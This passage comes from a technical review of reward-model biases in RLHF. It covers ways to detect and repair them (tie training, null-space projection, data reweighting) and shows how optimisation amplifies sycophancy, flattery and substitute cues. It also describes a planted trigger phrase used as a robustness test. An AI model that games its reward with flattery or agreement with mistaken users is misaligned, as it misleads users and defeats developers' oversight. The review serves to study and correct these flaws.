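Here t is the share of ties in the training data, and k is the variance of the cues in ties divided by their variance in ordinary pairs. If k is 5, 10% ties reduce the weight to at most 64% of its original value, and 25% ties reduce it to at most 38%.

The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size almost perfectly matched quality.

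| Training data | Same association as in training | No association | Reversed association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Comparing the two kinds of tie matters because both add the same amount of data. The ties probably did not remove the dependence completely, since a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well on all three tests, unless some are harder than others.

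Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that ties are most useful where the model trained on ordinary pairs has the largest score gap between the two responses. On a similar hotel task with the association reversed, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. An auditor who has run an editing test already has the ties and their score gaps, since a counterfactual pair of equal quality is a tie and the change in score is its gap. The auditor can therefore also use the pairs that reveal a bias to train against it.

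The blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes letting raters mark two responses as about equally good, and keeping these pairs instead of discarding them. It argues that varied ties can reduce dependence on unidentified cues, provided that the two responses in some of the ties differ in those cues.

Moya and colleagues assume that people's preferences do not change when a cue changes but quality stays the same. If raters like length for its own sake, they will call two responses equal when the shorter one is better, and training on that tie will preserve their bias. Ties are therefore better suited to correcting errors that arise in training than biases the reward model copies from its raters. All the experiments used artificial cues, so it is also unclear how well ties would work on ordinary preference data.

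### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts with what its base model learned from a huge amount of text. Christian and colleagues investigated whether this affects its values by comparing ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They ran the search over one-word answers described earlier on 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world.

They sorted the answers using two categories from psychology. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". As answers to "the greatest thing", the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups gave high scores to communion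 words. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based models.

The same difference appeared in the base models before any reward training. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

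To look beyond a fixed list of words, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities p and q that Gemma and Llama gave to each token:

difference = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The first factor keeps the difference small for tokens that neither model is likely to use. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the difference is 0.48. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the ratio is much larger, but the difference is almost zero. Llama's strongest relative preference was for "Freedom", and apart from a formatting mark, Gemma's was for "Love". "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

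The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. When they used the roughly 77,000 pairs in Skywork's version 0.2 data, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. When they varied the amount of data from another collection, they needed about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow on the Skywork data, and it still differed from both other models after training on 106,000 pairs from the other collection. The threshold of 100,000 therefore applies only to one pair of base models and one contrast in values. The models were also small, with two or three billion parameters. None of the ten existing reward models in the study came from the Skywork-V2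 series, so the results don't show whether 26 million pairs would remove the difference.

The gap probably persists because few preference pairs require a rater to choose between freedom and love. Without evidence from the pairs, training would do little to change what the base model already favours. If so, pairs that directly contrast the two values should narrow the gap faster than the same number of general pairs.

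### Is a value leaning a shallow heuristic?

A consistent preference for "love" or "freedom" as the answer to the question about the greatest thing can involve understanding what the words mean, unlike a preference for bold type. It therefore may not be a shallow heuristic, even though both answers are reasonable.

Asking for the "worst" thing as well helps to separate the two, because a liking for the word itself should not depend on the question. Christian and colleagues compared the two groups of models on both questions, using a second dictionary of moral terms as well:

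| Words about | Models that rank them higher as the "greatest" thing | Models that rank them higher as the "worst" thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

The differences for agency, communion and care reverse when the question is reversed, as differences in values should, but those for authority, loyalty and sanctity do not. This suggests that the models respond partly to the words themselves. The same method thus seems to have found both kinds of fault, differences in values and sensitivity to wording.

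The two problems need different remedies. Training on ties could teach a reward model to ignore an irrelevant word. Before anyone can correct a value leaning, someone has to decide what the balance should be. The study had no human standard for agency and communion, so it can't show whether Llama, Gemma or neither is closer to what people want. Scoring both values equally would also be a choice, and a poor one for a user who has asked for advice on becoming more independent. Developers can at least measure the leanings of several base models before picking one. They should also test longer answers, such as career advice that emphasises either independence or family, because a leaning in one-word answers may not carry over to them.

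### Separating the data from the base model

To find out how much of a bias comes from the preference data and how much from the base model, an auditor could train reward models from two base models on each of two datasets. A bias that changes with the dataset but not the base model probably comes from the data, and one that changes with the base model but not the dataset probably comes from pretraining. Each combination needs several runs, because two runs with the same data and base model can also differ.

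Fein and colleagues tested two Skywork-V2 models of the same size, trained on the same data but built on different base models. Both penalised wordy mathematics solutions, but the Qwen-based model lost almost twice as much accuracy as the Llama-based one. The shared data may explain why both models penalised wordiness, while the base model seems to affect how strongly they did so.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) traced a bias to individual training pairs. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's version 0.2 data, then sampled many slightly altered copies of its weights. If the copies that fit a certain pair better also tend to do worse on a benchmark, emphasizing that pair in training should lower the benchmark score. They calculated this effect for every pair, then reweighted the pairs to make the model rely less on length and formatting, and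 retrained it.

They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles:

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Retrained with new weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |

The difference between the first and third columns fell from 45 points to 17, so the model became much less dependent on style. It did not get better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. RM-Bench results also determined the new weights, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check.

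As a side effect, the reweighting made the model much worse at recognising good answers to safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer. Because each weight applied to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace most of this decline to a small class of pairs, and they confirmed the link by ablation.

The same weights, without recalculation, also reduced the style bias in reward models built on smaller and larger versions of Gemma 2. They worked only partly on Llama 3.1 8B. The pairs that cause a style bias in one base model therefore overlap with those that cause it in another, but a developer who changes the base model would need to trace the bias again.

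## Removing a heuristic and checking what replaces it

Once an auditor has found a cue that wrongly affects the score, developers can try to remove its influence by changing the reward model's activations, training method, or training data. Even if a repair weakens that influence, it may also remove information the reward model needs or lead the policy to exploit a different cue.

### Null-space projection

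The cheapest repair starts from a probe. Null-space projection subtracts from an activation h the part that lies along the probe's direction v, which has length one:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

The number α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes that part completely. To remove several cues at once, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular to each other and then subtract each one. They edit only the activation that the reward head reads. With a linear reward head, the new score is

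r′ = r − α(w·v)(v·h)

The repair therefore subtracts α(w·v) times the probe's output, v·h, from the score. This is equivalent to replacing the weight vector w with w − α(w·v)v, so it needs no retraining. Moving an activation one unit along v now changes the score by (1 − α)(w·v) instead of w·v. This change is zero at α = 1 and reverses sign when α is above 1.

Suppose the first entry of an activation measures correctness, the second measures length, and w = (1, 0.5) with no bias term. A correct, concise answer produces (3, 1), and a wrong, long one produces (2, 5).

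| Direction removed | α | Score of correct, concise answer | Score of wrong, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Length (0, 1) | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Length (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Length (0, 1) | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Correctness (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Removing the length direction corrects the ranking, and removing the correctness direction doubles the wrong answer's lead. A real probe may mix the two directions. If the auditor's "length" probe is (0.6, 0.8), projecting it out fully changes w to (0.4, −0.3). The reward model then rewards correctness 60% less and penalises length, which it previously rewarded.

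### What projection repaired

Fein and colleagues applied full-strength projection to the biases they measured in five reward models. The length column shows accuracy with a wordy correct solution minus accuracy with a concise one, and the hedging column shows the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged. Values in both columns should be close to zero.

| Reward model | Length effect, before → after | Hedging loss, before → after |
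|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 |

The same method reduced both DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and the newer models' penalty on them, because w·v can be positive or negative. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For AllenAI's model, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as expected after removing a length penalty. A developer who looked only at this correlation would conclude that the repair had made AllenAI's model worse.

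The length projection lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. Fein and colleagues had allowed a generous loss of up to five points, but no model lost more than 2.2. DeBERTa was already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. On the mathematics pairs, its accuracy without the length cue was about 46%, so with the heuristic removed, it had almost no ability to judge the solutions.

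Each reward model also picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, before and after the repair. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, the repaired models' picks beat the original models' picks in a length-controlled comparison for four of the five reward models. The repaired version of AllenAI's model won 46% of the time.

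The hedging repair removed Skywork-V2 Llama 8B's general preference for directness, which also seems to have exposed some useful information about the model's own uncertainty. Before projection, the model scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it could rank that answer first. After projection, it scored the direct version higher 65% of the time when it ranked the correct answer first and 34% of the time when it didn't. However, it now often scores a hedged correct answer above a direct one, even on questions it gets right.

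The direction also captured more than the one phrase used to build it. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where the projection changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.4 for the responses preferred before the projection and 3.3 for those preferred after it.

### Too much projection

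The researchers used the same method on the labels of low, medium and high confidence and varied the strength. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether it had ranked the correct answer first.

| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
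| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. At a strength of α = 1.5, the correlation almost disappeared in all four newer models. A possible reason is that, under the formula, this strength reverses the effect of each direction at half its original size. Developers therefore need to choose the strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

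Projection can also change the gaps between scores. In one Skywork-V2 model, the hedging projection reduced the average gap between right and wrong responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. If the developer trains a policy with the same β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model becomes about four times as strong relative to the reward.

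### Why agreement is harder to remove

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues computed a direction from answers that repeat the user's suggestion and answers that don't. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, projecting out this direction reduced how often Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B followed a wrong suggestion from 37% to 16%. But it also reduced how often the model followed a correct suggestion when it would have been wrong without one, from 57% to 17%. On mathematics, projecting out the direction made AllenAI's model follow wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and correct ones less often (28%, down from 96%).

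A linear correction lowers an answer's score according to how strongly the activation indicates agreement, whether or not the user is right. To treat the two cases differently, it would need a direction that distinguishes agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with a correct one. The researchers trained a linear classifier to find such a direction in each reward model. Given one example of each kind, the classifiers told them apart 49% to 77% of the time, where 50% is chance. The equivalent figures for length were 84% to 100%.

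They then removed the direction each length classifier had found and trained a new classifier. In AllenAI's model, the new classifier did no better than chance, so one direction had carried nearly all the linearly readable information about length. In Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B, it still reached 77%, so removing one direction left some of that information in the model.

### Removing style features and neurons

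Projection at the last layer can't remove a cue that earlier layers have already combined with judgments of content. SteerRM, described earlier, avoids this problem by removing ten formatting features from early layers. Sun and colleagues found these features by comparing 500 formatted responses with plain versions that kept the same words. They then set the ten features to zero and replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Reconstruction alone changed the scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, so some of the effect may not come from removing the ten features.

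They tested the repair on RM-Bench, which has plainer and more elaborate versions of each answer. The right answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs. Removing a bias towards elaborate answers should narrow the gap in accuracy between the two, so some loss on easy pairs is expected. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles shows whether the repair also damaged the model's ability to judge content.

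SteerRM raised accuracy on hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points, but lowered it by 5.1 points on easy pairs and 1.0 on matched pairs. The features don't always transfer well between models. When SteerRM took features found in a Skywork model and removed them from a reward model called Tulu, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on hard pairs but fell from 92% to 54% on easy pairs. Tulu went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, and its average accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

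Sun and colleagues argue that a repair needs the autoencoder. When they instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. However, this edit is harsher than null-space projection, so the result doesn't show that projection would fail. It subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones, and repeats this layer after layer, although each layer's average difference already includes differences carried over from earlier layers. At the last layer, subtracting one fixed vector from both responses would change no rankings because the effects would cancel out.

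*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons. The researchers measured length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type in 500 examples, and found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each cue, positively or negatively. When scoring a new response, they set these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. The neurons associated with bold type, for example, then have the same values however much bold type a response contains.

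They compared this method with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts a thousandth of a point per character. The other, a regression method from Huang and colleagues, estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. The researchers consider it an advantage that the neuron method largely avoids losing accuracy on easy pairs. But an edit that barely changes accuracy on either easy or hard pairs has not removed much bias. For FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, the gap between accuracy on easy and hard pairs went from 38.6 points before the edit to 39.9 after it.

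The edited reward models were still useful for choosing training data. The researchers used them to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on the resulting pairs with DPO. Length-controlled win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and language model, and raw win rates rose in three. The responses hardly changed in length, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement.

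### Reweighting the training data

Editing a trained network leaves in place the data that taught it the heuristic. Wang and colleagues, whose study of Gemma 2 9B traced a style bias to individual preference pairs, reweighted those pairs and trained the reward model again. For each pair z they calculated its susceptibility, which predicts how a benchmark loss φ would respond to giving that pair more weight:

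susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

The covariance is over the slightly altered copies of the model described earlier. ℓ_z is a copy's loss on pair z, and L is its average loss over all pairs. A negative susceptibility means that giving z more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then aimed to raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on matched and hard ones. They solved for the smallest set of weight changes that would do this. About 5% of the pairs ended up with negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

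The 14-point gain on hard pairs and the matching loss on easy ones, described earlier, varied by type of question. In general conversation, accuracy on hard and easy pairs ended up almost equal, at about 66%. On requests that a chatbot should answer, accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44 points. Most of that fall came from a small class of 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method gave these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. In effect, it treated a sensible lesson about unnecessary refusals as a preference for length. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the loss from 44 points to 13, while accuracy on hard pairs still rose by 14.6 points.

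Setting separate targets for each type of question nearly eliminated this side effect. They raised accuracy on hard pairs by 10.2 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. Weights based only on length overcorrected, leaving the reward model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones.

In the table below, the style gap is accuracy on easy pairs minus accuracy on hard pairs. A negative gap means the model now favours the plainer answer. The base models and training data differ between rows, so the table is not a controlled comparison of the methods.

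| Repair | Reward model | Style gap, before → after | Change on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Average of six | 41.9 → 29.5 | −1.0 |
| Neuron intervention | GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | 41.0 → 38.6 | +0.4 |
| Neuron intervention | FsfairX | 38.6 → 39.9 | 0.0 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 38.6 → 22.8 | +1.4 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | 38.6 → −20.4 | −1.6 |
| Reweighting, simple target | Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 → 17.0 | −1.5 |
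| Reweighting, detailed target | Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 → 29.4 | +0.6 |

None of the repairs improved results on matched pairs by more than 1.4 points, so reducing a bias towards style did little to improve the models' judgment of content. The simple length penalty also did well, although it requires almost no computation. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, and each new target requires another training run. The comparison in this table also favours the reweighting, because its weights came from RM-Bench results.

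### Separating quality from cues during training

Developers can also change the training procedure so that the reward head never receives the unwanted information. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, converts the final activation into two lists of numbers, called causal and non-causal factors. Several parts of the training loss determine what goes into each:

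- The reward head uses only the causal factors and learns from the usual preference loss.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal factors carry.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original activation from both lists, so the network can't simply discard what the reward head doesn't need.
- A second head tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal factors. Training reverses this head's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, which pushes information about preferences out of the non-causal factors.

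On dialogue data, CausalRM matched people's choices 72.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. The gain was larger in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with the ordinary model.

The researchers also planted a heuristic by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. Planting the phrase lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

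This robustness is surprising because the training loss contains no definition of quality. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. The phrase therefore helped predict people's choices, and the reversed gradient should push such information out of the non-causal factors. The limit on information may have reduced the causal factors' use of the phrase, but a comparison method that relied on a similar limit lost 4.0 points. The experiment is good evidence that the method helps with this cue, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the method will remove others.

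The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to name the cue. During training, a second network predicts the cue, such as which response is longer, from the final activations of both responses in a pair. Training also adds a penalty based on an estimate of the mutual information between the activations and the cue, a measure that includes relationships a linear probe would miss. If the activations contained no information about which response was longer, the reward model's choice between them could not depend on it. But the penalty applies even to information that doesn't affect the score, and it may remove evidence of quality that accompanies length.

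### When another cue takes over

These methods all aim to make the score depend less on a cue. Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens to the policy afterwards. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork-V2 Llama 8B with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

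| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

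Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, a policy that can no longer gain points from length gains them from a related cue instead. A simpler possible explanation in this experiment is that a policy under pressure to be brief may drop its hedges and reasoning, which would raise confidence and lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. Training another policy on the length penalty alone would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the repair improved length, the cue it targeted, but made the answers worse.

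A small calculation shows how substitution can happen even when a repair changes the score in only one respect. Suppose the score gives one point per standard deviation of length and one point per standard deviation of confidence. Let ρ be the correlation between the two in the starting policy's responses, let both follow a normal distribution, and let β be 1. The policy that best trades off score against the penalty for moving away then changes its average confidence by

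change in confidence = points for confidence + ρ × points for length

| ρ | Change in confidence, original score | Change in confidence, length points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If longer responses contain more hedges, ρ is negative. The original score's points for length then also favour hedges, which keeps confidence lower. Without those points, confidence rises more. When ρ is positive, the same repair makes confidence rise less. Every row uses the same score and repair, but confidence changes by different amounts, so, as noted earlier, tests on a fixed set of responses can't predict the outcome.

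Lamparth and colleagues found a similar link between length and sycophancy. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt. Penalizing length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not measurably do so in the GRPO experiment.

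They classify repairs by what happens to the trained policy:

| True quality of responses | Other unwanted cues stay the same | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful repair | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a repair had worked. Twelve showed better results from the trained policy but did not report what happened to a stated set of other cues.

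### When a correction works only on average

A correction can also fail because developers fitted it across prompts instead of among answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt calls for short answers, and its 100-word and 200-word answers both score 2. Another calls for long answers, and its 400-word and 500-word answers both score 5. The score doesn't vary with length within either prompt, but across all four answers it rises by 0.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.9 points below the shorter one. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so it would now pick the shorter one in both cases.

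Huang and colleagues' length regression showed this pattern when Lamparth and colleagues tested it on 64 responses to each of a set of open-ended prompts. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, which looks like success. Among responses to the same prompt, the results were quite different:

| Reward model | Original correlation | After length regression | After null-space projection |
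|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 |

After the regression, all four newer models penalised length, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, the regression produced a preference for length instead, and the accuracy of the solutions picked by AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

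Null-space projection did better here, partly because Fein and colleagues had fitted it to the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, which suits this test. But a correlation close to zero did not guarantee better answers. Projection almost eliminated the correlation for AllenAI's model, yet the answers the modified model picked lost to those the original model picked.

### Checks for a repair

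These failures suggest several tests to run before using a repaired reward model:

1. Measure the cue's effect on new counterfactual pairs and among responses to the same prompt. Include kinds of prompt that played no part in fitting the repair.
2. Measure accuracy on pairs with matching styles, and report each type of question separately. An average can hide a collapse like the one on requests a chatbot should answer.
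3. Test cases where the cue is useful, such as requests for detail, justified hedges and suggestions from a user who is right.
4. Compare the spread of scores before and after the repair. If it has changed, rescale the scores or adjust β before training a policy.
5. If quality falls, try the repair at several lower strengths. If a weaker version improves on the original model, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the repair is probably removing something that matters to quality.
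6. Use the repaired model for best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Measure the quality of the responses with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
7. In those same responses, measure cues that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and an automatic search for biases can suggest others. Passing this check rules out substitution only among the cues the developer measured.

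## Deciding how far to rely on a reward model

A developer who has audited a reward model, and perhaps repaired it, still has to decide what to use it for. A bias that rarely changes which of two responses scores higher can spread to almost every response once a policy is trained on the score. The same audit result can therefore justify using a reward model to compare responses but not to train a policy.

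### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose the quality of a model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One response in five contains a compliment to the user, which has nothing to do with quality. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.1 points for the compliment. In a single comparison the bias looks minor, since a response with the compliment beats one without it 59.5% of the time instead of 50%. Best-of-N selection gives these results:

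| N | Picks with the compliment | Average quality of the pick | Average quality with an unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 42% | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 78% | 0.962 | 0.985 |
| 256 | 99.5% | 0.981 | 0.996 |

Only a response with the compliment can score above 1, and one response in 50 does. A set of four responses probably contains none that do, but a set of 256 almost certainly contains at least one, so the highest-scoring response in the larger set will almost certainly have the compliment.

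Quality keeps rising in this example, so a developer who measured only quality would see nothing wrong while nearly every answer came to flatter the user. Quality would fall only if there were a further problem, such as the cue itself making answers worse or the reward model making larger mistakes on the unusual responses that strong selection finds.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when optimising against a reward model starts to reduce quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then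 fell.

They measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of the log ratio in the RLHF penalty. For best-of-N it is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each proxy, the gold scores followed

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

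The first curve peaks at d = a/2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies. If a proxy's only fault were well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never drop. The gold scores did drop, so these proxies must have had other faults.

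The gold model was also a reward model, so any bias it shared with the proxies counted as quality. People might have noticed a decline in quality before the gold score fell.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length in those methods did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

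Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. K should therefore grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

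The experiments clearly show diminishing returns, since formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M fit much worse. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Their theory assumes that the labels have no systematic bias, so the extra divergence that more data permits would not be safe if raters shared a preference for flattery.

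### When agreement outscores correction

Gao and colleagues' curves show the total effect of a reward model's faults. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training will increase one behaviour, agreeing with a user who is wrong.

RLHF with a drift penalty of strength β ideally multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement therefore becomes more common on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. This is nearly the same as comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can decide the result when it is weak.

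Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives nine in ten agreeing responses a score of 0 and the other one in ten, which are unusually persuasive, a score of 4, so agreement scores only 0.4 on average.

| Penalty strength β | Responses that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 91% |

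The same reward model slightly reduces sycophancy when training is gentle but makes it the norm when training is aggressive. This model would pass an audit that compares only average scores.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the score gap to the raters. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns their preferences perfectly, agreement gets the higher average score when the average log-odds of raters choosing it over a correction are positive. Raters can therefore choose agreement in most comparisons even though it scores lower on average. Suppose they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

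To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the belief scored higher on average.

They then ran best-of-N with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. They had measured the score gap on a different model's responses, so the gap predicted the change in sycophancy on new responses.

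Corrections scored higher on most prompts, and the 30–40% figure does not show how large the score differences were. The responses also came from a model instructed to agree or correct, and a policy might express either one differently. Still, the finding means that a reward model can discourage sycophancy overall while encouraging it on a large minority of questions.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a mistaken user. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing, which would be 0.85 points in the example above with β = 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it. The remedy needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and the user's mistake, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

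### Goblins in ChatGPT

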